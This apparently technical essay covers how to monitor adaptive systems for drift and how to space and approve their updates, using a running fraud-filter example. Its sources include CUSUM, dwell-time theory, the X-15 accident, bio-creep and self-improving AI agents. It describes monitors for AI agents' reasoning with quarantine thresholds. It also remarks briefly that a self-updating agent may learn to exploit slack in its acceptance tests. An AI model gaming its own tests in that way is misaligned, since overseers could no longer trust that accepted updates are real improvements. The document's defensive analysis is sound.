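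The weakness of risk tracking is that it averages over the whole period since launch. Suppose the filter has run at a 1% fraud rate for 100,000 payments, the tolerance is half a percentage point, and the rate then doubles. Even with perfect measurement, the average reaches 1.5% only after another 100,000 payments. CUSUM avoids this delay by resetting its running total to zero whenever the total would go negative. A company that prefers risk tracking should restart the average regularly, for instance at every review.

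### When labels are late or missing

The delays so far count only payments with known outcomes. At 500 payments a day, an alarm that needs 3,500 payments takes a week, but if each label arrives ten days after its payment, the alarm comes on about day 17. *CGR-CUSUM* compared methods for monitoring implant failure rates at hospitals. A CUSUM that classed each implant by whether it had failed within a year generally signalled a year later than charts that counted each failure as it happened. The faster charts also did not flag all the same hospitals as the CUSUM.

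The filter could similarly use early evidence. In the card data described earlier, about 30% of defrauded cards were blocked within a day of the first fraud. If the company counts only those early confirmations, a doubling of fraud appears as a rise from 0.3% to 0.6% of payments. The divergence drops to 0.0012, and detection takes about 11,900 payments instead of 3,500, but the labels arrive after one day instead of ten.

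| Payments a day | Days until alarm, waiting for all labels | Days until alarm, first-day labels only |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 17 | 25 |
| 5,000 | 11 | 3 |

A small company is better off waiting, while a large one should use the early labels. However, if banks start to confirm fraud faster, the early count rises even when fraud hasn't increased.

Sometimes labels never arrive, so a monitor can't count errors directly. Schirmer and colleagues extended risk tracking to image classifiers that adjust their own weights from unlabelled images. Their monitor counts how often the model's uncertainty exceeds a cutoff, then subtracts an allowance for uncertain answers that were right. The allowance comes from 1,000 labelled images collected before deployment. On heavily corrupted images, the alarm went off within 25 steps for every adaptation method they tested. It did not go off on satellite photographs,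 where errors rose but stayed within the tolerance.

The approach depends on the model being less certain when it is wrong. With methods that adapt only a model's last layer, uncertainty was so poor at separating right answers from wrong ones that the alarm failed under severe corruption, and the researchers had to use a different signal. The fraud filter would have the same problem after concept drift, because its model would give the new frauds low scores with full confidence, and a monitor that relies on those scores would not raise an alarm.

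### How updates hide a change

An adaptive system can also prevent its monitor from detecting a change by correcting part of it. Suppose an attack would raise fraud to 2% of approved payments, labels arrive immediately, and each update lowers the threshold enough to block some of the new fraud. The table shows the expected movement of the CUSUM, ignoring resets.

| Payments since the change | Fraud among approved payments | Change in the sum | Sum |
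|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | 2.0% | +1.96 | 1.96 |
| 501–1,000 | 1.6% | +0.55 | 2.51 |
| 1,001–1,500 | 1.3% | −0.50 | 2.00 |
| 1,501–2,000 | 1.3% | −0.50 | 1.50 |

Once fraud falls below 1.44%, the sum starts to shrink, and any later alarm would be due to chance. The updates stopped most of the additional fraud, but they did so by blocking more payments, including some legitimate ones, and the monitor doesn't count those. Without an alarm, the reviewers never learn that an attack took place. If the attack grows, the filter has less room left to respond.

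Schirmer's group observed the same effect in an experiment that gradually added noise to images. A model that adapted took longer to exceed its error limit than one with fixed weights, but it still exceeded the limit as the noise increased. A monitor that checked only the error would have given no warning before then.

Updates can also distort the signal. TENT, the adaptation method in that experiment, changes the weights to make the model more confident. The model's uncertainty therefore tends to shrink whether or not its answers improve, and a fixed cutoff flags fewer cases over time. Schirmer's monitor recalculates the cutoff after each update, using the same labelled images. Risk-adjusted CUSUM has a similar flaw in systems that retrain their scoring model. The new model predicts more fraud, which raises the expected rate, so the monitor no longer flags the increase.

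The remedy is to run a frozen copy of the reviewed version alongside the live system and measure drift against it. For the filter, this means estimating how much fraud a threshold of 0.80 would let through today. If the live threshold is now 0.75, the company has to let through a small random sample of payments scored between 0.75 and 0.80 to make that estimate. Changes in the threshold are also a useful signal. If it has moved in the same direction for seven nights, the filter is probably responding to something other than noise, even if its fraud rate looks normal.

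### Adapt faster or freeze

Views differ on whether an alarm should let the system adapt, as in Soriano's forecasting model, or stop all updates and alert a reviewer.

The case for adapting is that an alarm is the best evidence the system will ever have that its settings are out of date. Accumulating errors makes that evidence much better than a single observation. If Soriano's running total keeps 90% of its value at each step, a steady excess error builds up to ten times its size, while the standard deviation of random noise grows to at most 2.3 times its original value. Freezing at this point also has a cost. With fraud at 2%, the filter lets through five more frauds a day than before, and a reviewer may take days to respond. (The 90% rule has a blind spot as well. A steady excess smaller than a tenth of the threshold can't set off the alarm without help from noise.)

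The case for freezing updates after an alarm is that the alarm signals a change without identifying its cause, which may be the updates themselves. Schirmer and colleagues deliberately caused such a failure by making TENT's steps too large. After a few updates, the model assigned every image to the same class. Their monitor detected the collapse soon afterwards, but adapting faster would have been the wrong response because overly large updates had caused the problem. They regard an alarm as a sign that people may need to take the model offline and retrain it.

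Neither policy is right for every alarm, and the copy of the reviewed version helps to choose between them.

| Live system | Reviewed version on the same data | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Equally worse | Environment drift | Adapt faster, if the conditions below hold |
| Worse | No worse | The system's own updates | Freeze and restore the reviewed version |
| No worse | Worse | Drift that updates have absorbed | Keep running and inform the reviewers |

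Faster adaptation makes sense when labels from the new regime arrive promptly, the settings can correct the problem, and someone can quickly undo a bad update. It is dangerous if outsiders can influence the feedback, because an attacker could set off the alarm on purpose and then steer the updates that follow. The fraud filter's labels arrive late, so its updates should stop. If staff checked a hundred payments by hand on the day of the alarm, the company would have fresh evidence and could reasonably let the threshold move again.

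The experiments don't show that adapting is the better policy. Soriano's model showed no clear gain from updates on real data, and none of the studies compared the two policies on the same live system.

### A quick look before a shutdown

Using one response for every alarm also means that one threshold decides both when to flag a possible problem and when to shut the system down. A threshold low enough to catch problems early will often shut down a healthy system, and one high enough to avoid that will catch problems late. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) separates the two decisions in a design for AI agents at financial institutions.

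One monitor converts an agent's written reasoning into vectors and measures the distance between the average of the latest 100 runs and an average recorded at validation. Its designers monitor reasoning because an agent could keep approving 73% of credit applications while its reasons for approval change. They acknowledge that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. If the distance exceeds a limit δ, a person reads a sample of recent reasoning while the agent keeps working. If it exceeds 1.5δ, or the first warning stays unresolved for too many days, the system takes the agent offline until it passes validation again.

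In a simulation with 17 agents, the ten unchanged agents stayed below the limit δ, at 0.6δ to 0.9δ. The seven that the researchers had altered reached 3.3δ to 8.3δ, so the system quarantined all of them. This result is encouraging, but the simulated drift was large enough to make detection easy. No agent landed between δ and 1.5δ, so the human review, which is the main innovation, never took place.

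In the simulation, the researchers first considered setting δ by splitting the 500 validation runs into halves and measuring how far apart the two averages typically were. But an average of 250 runs varies less than an average of 100, so the resulting limit was much too tight and flagged unchanged agents in the highest risk tier about 90% of the time. Resampling with the same numbers of runs that the live monitor uses fixed this.

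The fraud filter can get the same two stages from one CUSUM. With a first threshold of 4, an analyst would get a false alarm about every 20,000 payments, or every 40 days, and would be alerted to a real doubling after roughly 830 labelled payments. The second threshold, at 13.8, would stop the updates after about 3,500 labelled payments. This gives the analyst more than five days to phone customers and look for a new fraud pattern before the automatic stop, and the analyst can stop the updates sooner if the cause looks serious. Taking the filter offline would let every fraud through, so the second stage should freeze the filter's threshold, or restore it to 0.80 if the reviewed version is doing better.

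## How long an update should stay in place before the next

Updates that follow one another too quickly can cause a failure, even when every setting works well if left alone. Control engineers, who design autopilots and other systems that correct their own errors, have studied adaptive systems since the 1950s. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces that history.

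### Stable settings, unstable switching

A setting is stable if errors shrink toward zero while it stays in place. Suppose the payments company can run its filter under setting A or B. Under both, staff clear half the open alerts and half the open complaints each day. Under A, the filter also flags other payments by anyone with an open complaint, so each complaint open in the morning adds two alerts by evening. Under B, it holds a customer's other payments while an alert is open, so each open alert adds two complaints. The company starts with 100 open alerts and 100 open complaints.

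| Schedule | Open cases after 2 days | After 4 days | After 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A throughout, or B throughout | 250 | 113 | 4 |
| A and B on alternate days | 650 | 2,913 | 263,000 |
| Five days of A, then five of B | 250 | 113 | 43 |

Settings A and B each clear the backlog if the company leaves that setting in place. Switching between them daily makes the backlog grow out of control, because A turns complaints into alerts and B turns those alerts back into complaints before staff can clear them. An automatic test that tried each setting separately would pass both.

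Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that switching among stable linear systems is safe if it is slow enough on average. The *dwell time* is how long a setting stays in place before the next switch. In simple form, suppose each update can multiply some measure of error by at most m, and the error then decays at rate r. After n updates in t days, the error is at most mⁿe^(−rt) times its starting value. This bound shrinks in the long run if the average gap between updates, t/n, is greater than

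(ln m)/r.

If an update can quadruple the error, and the error halves every two days, then ln m is 1.386 and r is 0.347 a day. The average gap must therefore exceed 1.386/0.347, or four days. At exactly four days, the error quadruples and then halves twice, returning to its starting level. With weekly updates, the error falls to 35% of its previous level each time, but with updates every three days it can grow by 41%.

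Because the condition guarantees safety even in the worst case, a system that breaks it may still be safe. The condition also allows occasional bursts of updates. Hespanha and Morse limit the number of updates in any period of length t to N₀ + t/τ, where τ is the average dwell time and N₀ allows for updates in quick succession. Three extra updates at once would not prevent the error from eventually dying away, but they could first multiply it by 4³, or 64, and customers could be affected in the meantime.

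*Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives an example in which a minimum gap is safe when every gap meets it, but unsafe when only the average does. A company that has tested updates at least five days apart therefore shouldn't assume that updates averaging five days apart are equally safe.

Smaller updates allow shorter gaps. If each one can raise the error by at most 10%, the formula gives a gap of 0.28 days. But splitting a large change into small steps saves no time if their effects multiply to the same total. Ten updates that each raise the error by 15% together quadruple it, so they need the same four days in total as a single update that quadruples it.

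Hespanha and Morse also analysed a rule that slows switching without a fixed waiting period. The system keeps a running error for each candidate setting, giving older errors less weight, and switches only when the current setting's error exceeds the lowest error among the others by a fraction h. The average time between switches is then at least ln(1 + h)/(2λk), where k is the number of candidates and 2λ is the rate at which old errors fade. With two candidate thresholds, errors that lose half their weight every 30 days, and h set to 25%, that average is at least 4.8 days. The guarantee still holds under bounded noise. However, the rule has to score settings that are not in use, and the fraud filter can't properly score a higher threshold because it is blocking some of the payments that threshold would allow.

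### Slow enough to see the effect

A change to the fraud filter's threshold takes time to have its full effect, because customers retry their payments or switch cards and fraudsters test the new limit. If the filter updates again during this period, its measurements mix the effects of several thresholds, and it may correct an error that was already disappearing. Engineers therefore want adaptation to be slower than the process it adjusts, a principle known as separation of time scales. Adaptation must still be faster than the environmental drift it is meant to follow.

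Late feedback makes the problem worse. Suppose the right threshold is 0.80, the live one is 0.76, and each update corrects half the error the feedback shows. The feedback is accurate but reflects the threshold in use three nights earlier.

| Night | Threshold, updated every night | Threshold, updated every fourth night |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 12 | 0.74 | 0.795 |
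| 19 | 0.87 | 0.799 |

The nightly filter reaches the right threshold, 0.80, after two nights. But the complaints arriving at that point are about payments blocked at 0.76, so the filter keeps raising the threshold and is well past 0.80 by the time complaints about that setting arrive. Each swing is larger than the last. The slower filter makes a quarter as many updates and settles, because the feedback it uses is always about its current threshold.

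Smaller corrections would help too. With a delay of d nights, the nightly swings die away only if the fraction corrected is below 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)), which is about 44% for a three-night delay and 15% for ten nights. To avoid any overshoot, the filter could correct no more than about 11% with a three-night delay and 3.5% with a ten-night delay. Vu and Morgansen, in *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays*, likewise guarantee stability only if the delays are limited and the average dwell time is long enough.

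For the fraud filter, a cautious gap between updates would be the time the error takes to settle plus the time the labels take to arrive. With four days for the error to settle and ten for the labels to arrive, the filter would be updated about every two weeks.

### The X-15 and its self-adjusting controller

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. Only one of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had the MH-96, a controller that adjusted its own *gain*, which is how strongly the control surfaces respond to a given error. High gain made the aircraft respond consistently at very different speeds and altitudes, but too much made it oscillate. The MH-96 raised the gain until the system was on the verge of instability and began to oscillate, then reduced it.

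The X-15-3's adaptive control system usually worked well. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky) reports that pilots generally rated the aircraft as high as or higher than the two with fixed gains, especially during re-entry. But NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) found that the gain was away from its target most of the time. As the aircraft descended into thicker air, its control surfaces rapidly became more effective, so the gain should have dropped just as fast. Slack in the mechanical controls delayed the drop and left the gain too high.

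On 15 November 1967, a minute after the X-15-3's launch, arcing in an experiment's motor disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. The aircraft slowly drifted off its heading, and about three minutes later it was in a spin. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstructed the final seconds in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. The aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive at 10:34:30. Seven seconds later the MH-96, its adaptive flight control system, began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces to their limits at 26 degrees a second. The aircraft began breaking up at 10:34:54, and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, was killed.

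The controller's share of the blame for this is disputed. Dydek's group simulated the flight, representing the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted, spun and oscillated much as the real one had, and the group concluded that the MH-96's gains were inadequate after this loss. The simulated aircraft completed the manoeuvre when they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller designed to allow for such losses and for the physical limits of the control surfaces.

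This shows that the controller could have failed in this way, but the researchers assumed the 80% loss and had no flight-recorded data from the crash. Their simulation also did not reproduce the recovery from the spin. They claim that every X-15 flight would have been safe with modern controllers, which goes well beyond the evidence from one simulated failure.

Barshi and colleagues spread the responsibility more widely. They attribute the break-up to loads from the controller's oscillations, but trace the accident to the arcing equipment, which nobody had tested for flight conditions. They think the flight was very likely recoverable if ground control had aborted it when malfunctions appeared. They also think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillations by disengaging the MH-96 when he took manual control, which the evidence indicates he forgot to do under an extremely heavy workload.

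According to the 1971 report, the MH-96 lowered its gain when it detected oscillations in a particular frequency range. On two flights, large commands saturated its electronics and masked those oscillations, so the gain rose when it should have fallen. A fraud filter that blocks more and more payments until complaints increase would have the same weakness. If the complaints line is full, recorded complaints stop rising, and the filter keeps blocking more payments.

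### How a small disturbance can drive settings away

By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable. The proofs assumed that engineers knew certain features of the machine's structure, including how quickly its output could respond to a command. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed what could happen when that assumption failed. Any physical system has some fast behaviour that the model omits and meets small, persistent disturbances, such as the hum from a power supply, and their counterexample depends on both.

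The simplest algorithm analysed changes each gain at a rate proportional to w × e, where w is a measured signal and e is the error. A persistent hum affects both. If w and e each contain a wave of height 0.1, rising and falling together, the product of the waves averages 0.005. With an adaptation rate of 1, this raises the gain by 0.005 a second, or 18 an hour, for as long as the waves last. The algorithm responds to the hum as if changing the gain could remove it, but no gain will.

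The rising gain eventually excites fast behaviour that the model leaves out. At some frequencies the machine responds so late that a correction arrives half a cycle out of step and adds to the error. Once the gain is high enough, the error grows with each correction.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded, in a report with the same title, that existing adaptive algorithms could not be used with confidence in practice. In the 1985 version, they limited this conclusion to machines with unmodelled dynamics and acknowledged that sufficiently varied inputs might help, though perhaps only against extremely small disturbances. This narrower claim is hardly reassuring, since they also maintained in that version that every physical system has unmodelled dynamics.

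The fraud filter could drift in a similar way. Suppose a faulty card terminal produces ten complaints a night. The software misclassifies them as complaints about blocked payments and raises the threshold by 0.002 each night. The complaints continue because the terminal is still broken, and after fifty nights the threshold has risen from 0.80 to 0.90.

### Dead zones, leakage and bounds

Engineers developed several remedies for this drift. A *dead zone* stops adaptation while the error is below a chosen size. *Leakage* continually pulls each setting back towards a default value. A *bound* stops the setting from passing a fixed limit. The table shows each remedy applied to the filter with the broken terminal.

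| Remedy | Threshold after 50 nights | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | The threshold keeps drifting |
| Ignore up to 12 excess complaints a night | 0.80 | Real errors of that size go uncorrected |
| Each night, remove 5% of the distance from 0.80 | 0.84 | The filter only partly makes changes it really needs |
| Never exceed 0.85 | 0.85 | The filter can't reach a better threshold above 0.85 |

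*Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2019) shows how to add a dead zone and bounds to a controller. The dead zone must be larger than the disturbance, so someone has to estimate the disturbance first. According to *Adaptive Control* (2024), a dead zone isn't always necessary to cope with unmodelled dynamics, but a small one is always useful in practice.

Leakage doesn't require an estimate of the disturbance. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) compares a controller with and without leakage. Without it, a persistent disturbance made the adapted parameters grow without bound even while the controller regulated its output very well, so monitoring only the output would not have revealed the drift.

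The drawback of leakage is that a setting no longer reliably estimates its correct value. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) adds that leakage leaves a residual error whose size depends on the true parameter, which is unknown. A reviewer who finds the filter at 0.84 can't tell from that number whether the right threshold is 0.84 or further away.

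Bounds address Rohrs's counterexample most directly. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, proved that bounds keep the whole adaptive system bounded for a class of simple machines that includes the counterexample. Choosing the bound is harder. *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017) found in experiments that a bound prevented drift, but reported no well-defined procedure for setting it. How to choose such limits for AI systems is a separate question.

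### What carries over to learned models

The dwell-time result matters most when one update is still affecting the system as the next arrives. Machine learning already uses very frequent updates, and Soriano's forecasting model updated at every step without becoming unstable. But its forecasts did not alter the values it was trying to predict, so a bad update could not disturb the data behind the next one.

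The formula requires values for m and r. The payments company could estimate them for its filter by changing the threshold once, leaving it alone, and recording how far errors rise and how quickly they fall. The estimates would be rough. If errors halve every four days instead of two, the minimum gap doubles from four days to eight. Also, m should be the worst possible jump, but the company can only measure jumps it has seen.

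Large learned models violate more of the assumptions. Hespanha and Morse start with a bounded family of settings, each known to be stable with at least a certain rate of decay. When a language model's weights change, the result is a setting nobody has studied. There may also be no single error to measure, because the same update can improve a model's answers about tax and make its answers about medicine worse. The average error may then return to its old level while the error on medical questions remains higher than before.

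For some settings, errors may not decay at all, which makes r zero. If an assistant stores a false memory, such as a note that a customer has closed an account, the error can remain until someone deletes the note. The minimum gap (ln m)/r then has no finite value, so spacing updates further apart can't make them safe. The assistant needs some way to correct or expire its memories so that errors decay.

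The formula therefore can't give a safe number of days for a large model, but it shows what to test. Developers should test each new version separately and also test sequences of updates at the speed the live system will use, with realistic delays in feedback. They should keep each update in place until its effects have settled and the feedback describes the new version. If updates come too fast for either to happen, no one can know whether the last change helped.

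## How small acceptable updates add up

A payments company can space out its updates, test every one, and still end up with a much worse filter than the one it reviewed. One reason is that automatic tests often allow a small loss with each update. No finite amount of data can prove that a new version is exactly as good as the old one, so the test accepts any version that isn't worse by more than a chosen amount, called the *non-inferiority margin*.

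Suppose the reviewed filter catches 80% of frauds and the margin, e, is half a percentage point. If each of n updates loses the whole margin, the total loss is n × e. After 20 such updates, the filter catches only 70% of frauds, although every update passed its test. *Compounding* is the build-up of individually acceptable updates into a total change that reviewers would have refused.

A test at the 5% level can also wrongly pass up to 5% of unacceptable updates. If a company tests twenty unacceptable updates and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is up to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If only ten of the twenty are unacceptable, it is up to 40%. Correlation between the tests would change these percentages, but not the average number of false passes, which is at most one for every twenty unacceptable updates.

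### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Many small errors do little harm if they largely cancel out. Suppose each update changes the share of frauds caught by 0.1 percentage points, up or down with equal probability. After 100 updates, the typical total change is 0.1 × √100, or one percentage point. If every update lowers the share, the total loss is ten percentage points.

Even a slight bias eventually produces the second pattern. If updates lose 0.02 points on average, with random variation of 0.1 points around that, the accumulated bias is as large as the typical accumulated random change after 25 updates and twice as large after 100. The bias is hard to see in any single update because the random variation is five times larger.

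Errors in a setting are less likely to cancel out than errors in performance. If the best threshold is 0.80, setting it higher or lower does harm, so a threshold that changes at random tends to get worse.

### Bio-creep

Drug trials have a similar problem. If each new drug only has to be "no worse" than the last one that passed, a series of successful trials can end with a drug much worse than the first. Researchers call this *bio-creep*. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied how it could arise in medical software that manufacturers may update under a plan agreed in advance. They thought the risk was greater than with drugs because software is much quicker and easier to change.

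The researchers treated approval as a series of hypothesis tests. In each test, they assumed the new version was unacceptable and approved it only if data collected after its submission were strong enough to reject that assumption. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An acceptable version was better on at least one measure and worse on the other by no more than the allowed margin.

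Two updates that are each acceptable under this definition can be unacceptable together. With a margin of 0.05, suppose the first update lowers sensitivity by 0.025 and raises specificity by 0.0125, and the second raises sensitivity by 0.0125 and lowers specificity by 0.025. Each is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they leave the software 0.0125 worse on both measures.

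A manufacturer might cause this unintentionally, by dropping some inputs to make the software cheaper or by repeatedly fitting its models too closely to the training data.

### Which version to compare with

How far losses can build up depends on which earlier version the test compares each update with. If it uses the last approved version, the total loss has no limit. If it uses the first version, a correct test keeps the total loss within one margin however many updates there are, but the software can lose everything it has gained since. Comparing each update with every approved version protects those gains, because a new version must stay within the margin of the best one so far.

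Feng and colleagues combined this last comparison with a limited allowance for error, set in their simulations at 0.2 over a window of 15 time steps. Each new test uses part of the allowance, which becomes available again once the test drops out of the window. If the manufacturer proposes one version per step and the rule divides the allowance evenly, each test has a significance level of a little over 1%, compared with 5% for the simpler rules. The expected number of bad approvals in any window is then at most 0.2, provided the population stays the same.

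With an infinite window, the rule never regains the error allowance it uses, so its tests become stricter until almost no update can pass. Statisticians call this alpha-death, after the symbol for a test's error level. But a very short window restores the allowance almost at once, so errors can build up over the years.

Under a second rule, a manufacturer also earns back allowance when a version proves strictly better than the last version that did so. Feng and colleagues deliberately gave no reward for ordinary approvals, because a manufacturer could then collect allowance by switching back and forth between two versions, each acceptable compared with the other.

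### What the simulations found

The researchers ran each simulation 50 times with a margin of 0.05. The table shows sensitivity under four kinds of proposal. The first two columns give the final value, and the last two give the average over the whole run.

| Rule | Slowly worsening (final) | Alternately better and worse (final) | Retrained on growing data (average) | Large improvements (average) |
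|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 | 0.682 |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 0.711 | 0.922 | 0.790 |
| Compare with last version, 5% level | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 | 0.771 |
| Compare with first version, 5% level | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 | 0.779 |
| Compare with all approved versions, limited allowance | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.753 |

The slowly worsening proposals followed the alternating pattern described above for 200 steps. The rule that compared each proposal only with the last version approved about nine of them, and sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715, a larger loss than the margin allowed for each update. The rule with the limited allowance approved about one, and sensitivity ended at 0.778. Feng and colleagues designed this case to cause bio-creep, so it shows that bio-creep can happen but not that it is common.

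In the second case, the proposals improved for 15 steps, then alternated between ten steps of getting worse and ten of getting better. Comparing with the first version now did badly, because that version was so weak that a proposal could beat it and still be much worse than the current software. This rule approved about 42 updates, many of which made the software worse, and finished at 0.749. Comparing with the last version gave the best final result by a small margin.

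The last two columns show how much performance a cautious rule loses when updates are mostly good. With retraining on growing data, the controlled rule averaged 0.825, compared with 0.922 for approving everything. The controlled rule averaged less because it accepted improvements later. All the rules that allowed updates still finished at about 0.95, since a strict test that misses a small improvement will usually detect the larger one that accumulates later. With large improvements, the controlled rule's average was about two points below that of the rule that compares with the last version, and the final values were again nearly equal.

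None of the rules is best in every column. The controlled rule is never far behind the other tests. That makes it a sensible choice for a company that doesn't know what kind of updates its system will propose. The simpler tests reach improvements sooner, so they may suit a company that has good reason to expect mostly improvements.

### When the ranking of versions changes

These results assume a constant population. Feng and colleagues also tested two kinds of environment drift, using proposals that were worse on average than the current version. In the first, the performance of all versions rose and fell together. The controlled rule approved almost nothing and did as well as a locked system, because the better version always stayed better.

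In the second, the versions' performance rose and fell at opposite times, so a bad proposal looked better for part of each cycle. The rule approved some of these proposals just before they got worse. Under the rule, sensitivity ended at 0.633, against 0.773 for the unchanged model. That gap exaggerates the difference because the run happened to end at a good moment for the unchanged model. But even averaged over the run, the rule, which was designed to prevent bad approvals, did worse than making no updates, with a sensitivity of 0.687 against 0.712.

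A stricter error level would not have solved this. The tests correctly measured which version had done better recently, but that did not predict which would do better next. The researchers therefore recommend using their rules only after checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable. For the fraud filter, that means checking whether thresholds that did better in one month also did better in the next.

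### One allowance for a whole lifetime

AI agents that edit their own prompts and tools can propose updates much faster than a medical manufacturer can. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stronger guarantee for such systems. Its method limits the probability of *ever* accepting an update that isn't an improvement. The method has no margin for slightly worse updates, and it never restores any of the allowed error probability once it has been used.

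One suggested schedule runs test k at the level δ/[k(k + 1)], where δ is the lifetime limit. These levels add up to no more than δ, however many tests there are. With δ at 5%, the first test runs at 2.5%, the second at 0.83% and the tenth at 0.045%.

By the tenth test, few modest improvements can pass. Wu and colleagues calculated how often their test would accept an improvement of 0.10 when each observation is either −1 or +1 and there are at most 512 observations. It would do so 28.7% of the time at the 5% level, but only 4.6% of the time at the tenth test's level. Even the best possible test at that level would accept the improvement 14.6% of the time. To pass more often, the agent would need more evidence for each update or larger improvements.

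Whether the extra protection is worthwhile depends on which errors it prevents. In their synthetic experiments, 3% to 4% of runs had at least one false acceptance under ordinary 5% tests. The lifetime limit reduced this to about 0.2%, but almost all of the errors it prevented were updates that made no difference. It also required more testing and gave worse final performance. Testing at all made a much bigger difference in another of their experiments, on choosing settings for a numerical calculation. Adopting whatever looked better on eight trial problems led to a harmful update in 76.5% of runs. Ordinary tests and the lifetime limit both reduced this to zero in 2,000 runs.

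In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) control a less demanding quantity, the share of accepted updates that lose more than the margin. They tested their method, TRUST, over 30 rounds of proposed updates to agents that answered reading questions or wrote programs. Under a rule that accepted any version with a higher validation score, 45.6% of accepted updates were not improvements on separate test questions, compared with 2.8% for TRUST. Two methods with a lifetime limit were so strict that one accepted no updates and the other accepted three across all its runs.

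Despite the 45.6%, the agents that accepted every apparent gain still improved by 23.6 percentage points on average, against 24.8 with TRUST, because their good updates outweighed the bad ones. But at some stage of the run they fell an average of 5.0 points from an earlier peak, compared with 0.05 points under TRUST. Those temporary losses matter if customers use the agent throughout the run.

TRUST doesn't rule out bio-creep, because it compares each update only with the last accepted version. Its proven lower limit on total improvement allows each accepted update to lose some performance, up to a margin. Gao and colleagues set the margin at 0.10 on a score from 0 to 1, so the guarantee would allow ten accepted updates to lower a perfect score nearly to zero. Nothing like this happened in their experiments. Also comparing each update with the reviewed version would limit the total loss.

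An agent that proposes its own updates may also learn to exploit any slack in the test. Sengupta's *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) likewise gives each successive test a smaller share of a single allowance, and rejects an edit when the result is uncertain. The individual tests have published proofs, but the paper does not claim to prove that they remain safe in combination with such an agent.

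### Learning how readily to approve

Feng's later method runs several approval rules at once, ranging from one that approves every update immediately to one that never makes a prediction. After each batch of labelled data, it gives more weight to the rules whose chosen models did well, and the live system combines the rules' choices using these weights.

Each batch multiplies a rule's weight by e^(−λ × loss), where λ sets the speed of learning. In Feng's simulations, λ averaged about 1.6. At that value, if one rule has a loss of 0.1 and another a loss of 0.3, the ratio of the first rule's weight to the second's rises 38% after one batch and almost fivefold after five such batches. A rule that approves too readily therefore loses influence soon after its updates start to fail.

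Declining to predict, which Feng calls abstaining, counts as a fixed loss δ, which could represent the cost of sending a patient to a specialist. (This δ is unrelated to Wu's lifetime limit.) The method can be set up so that its average loss never exceeds δ plus a margin. Because δ stays the same when the model changes, repeated updates can't gradually lower the standard, as they can when each version is the reference for the next. The limit may still be generous. In the simulations the margin was 60% of δ, so the guarantee allowed an average loss of up to 1.6δ.

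The guarantee also depends on demanding assumptions. The environment may respond to the model, but it must not change by more than a known amount from one step to the next. The monitoring data must represent the people or payments the system handles, and every observation must have a correct label.

The best fixed rule differed across four simulations, two of which included drift. A version of the learning method that searched over 12 rules matched or beat the best of four simple rules in every simulation. Feng also tried the method on ten years of intensive care records, where a locked model's loss in predicting deaths rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every quarterly retraining did best, with an average loss of 0.075. The learning method came close, at about 0.08, and gradually moved towards approving everything. On Yelp reviews, repeated testing was the best rule, and the learning method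 did almost as well.

The fraud filter could only partly use the idea, because staff could check few of the payments it left undecided, and the payments it blocks have no labels.

### Why a test set wears out

All these methods need test data, and a company may be tempted to reuse the same data. The fraud filter's automatic test replays last month's labelled payments every night. After enough nights, a version may pass because it suits those particular payments.

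Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and its developer tests it on 1,000 cases. The measured accuracy typically differs from the true value by about 0.95 percentage points. If the developer tries 100 variants that are no better than the original, and their errors are independent, the best will appear about 2.4 points better by luck. A developer who keeps that variant and builds the next 100 from it will fit the model to the quirks of those 1,000 cases.

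Wu's group saw an image classifier's apparent gain disappear in a second test. They trained three candidates and chose the one that did best on a set of development images, where it beat the current model by 0.43 points. In 25,000 random draws from separate images, it was 0.02 points worse, a difference too small to show that the candidate was harmful.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to build a reusable holdout, a test set that stays valid through many rounds of testing. One rounds the reported results to a coarse grid, and the other adds random noise to them. Either way, the developer learns less about individual test cases and so has less information to overfit to. But existing methods need extremely large datasets for their guarantees to be meaningful.

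They therefore studied the least detailed answer, in which the developer learns only whether an update passed. Even this leaks information, because the developer can choose the next update based on the last result. There is one possible first update, two possible second updates, four possible third updates and so on, which makes 2^T − 1 possible tests over T rounds. A simple correction divides the 5% error level among all of these tests.

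| Rounds | Possible tests | Level for each test | Labelled cases needed, compared with one 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 1 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.005% | 3.6 times |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 0.000005% | 6.2 times |

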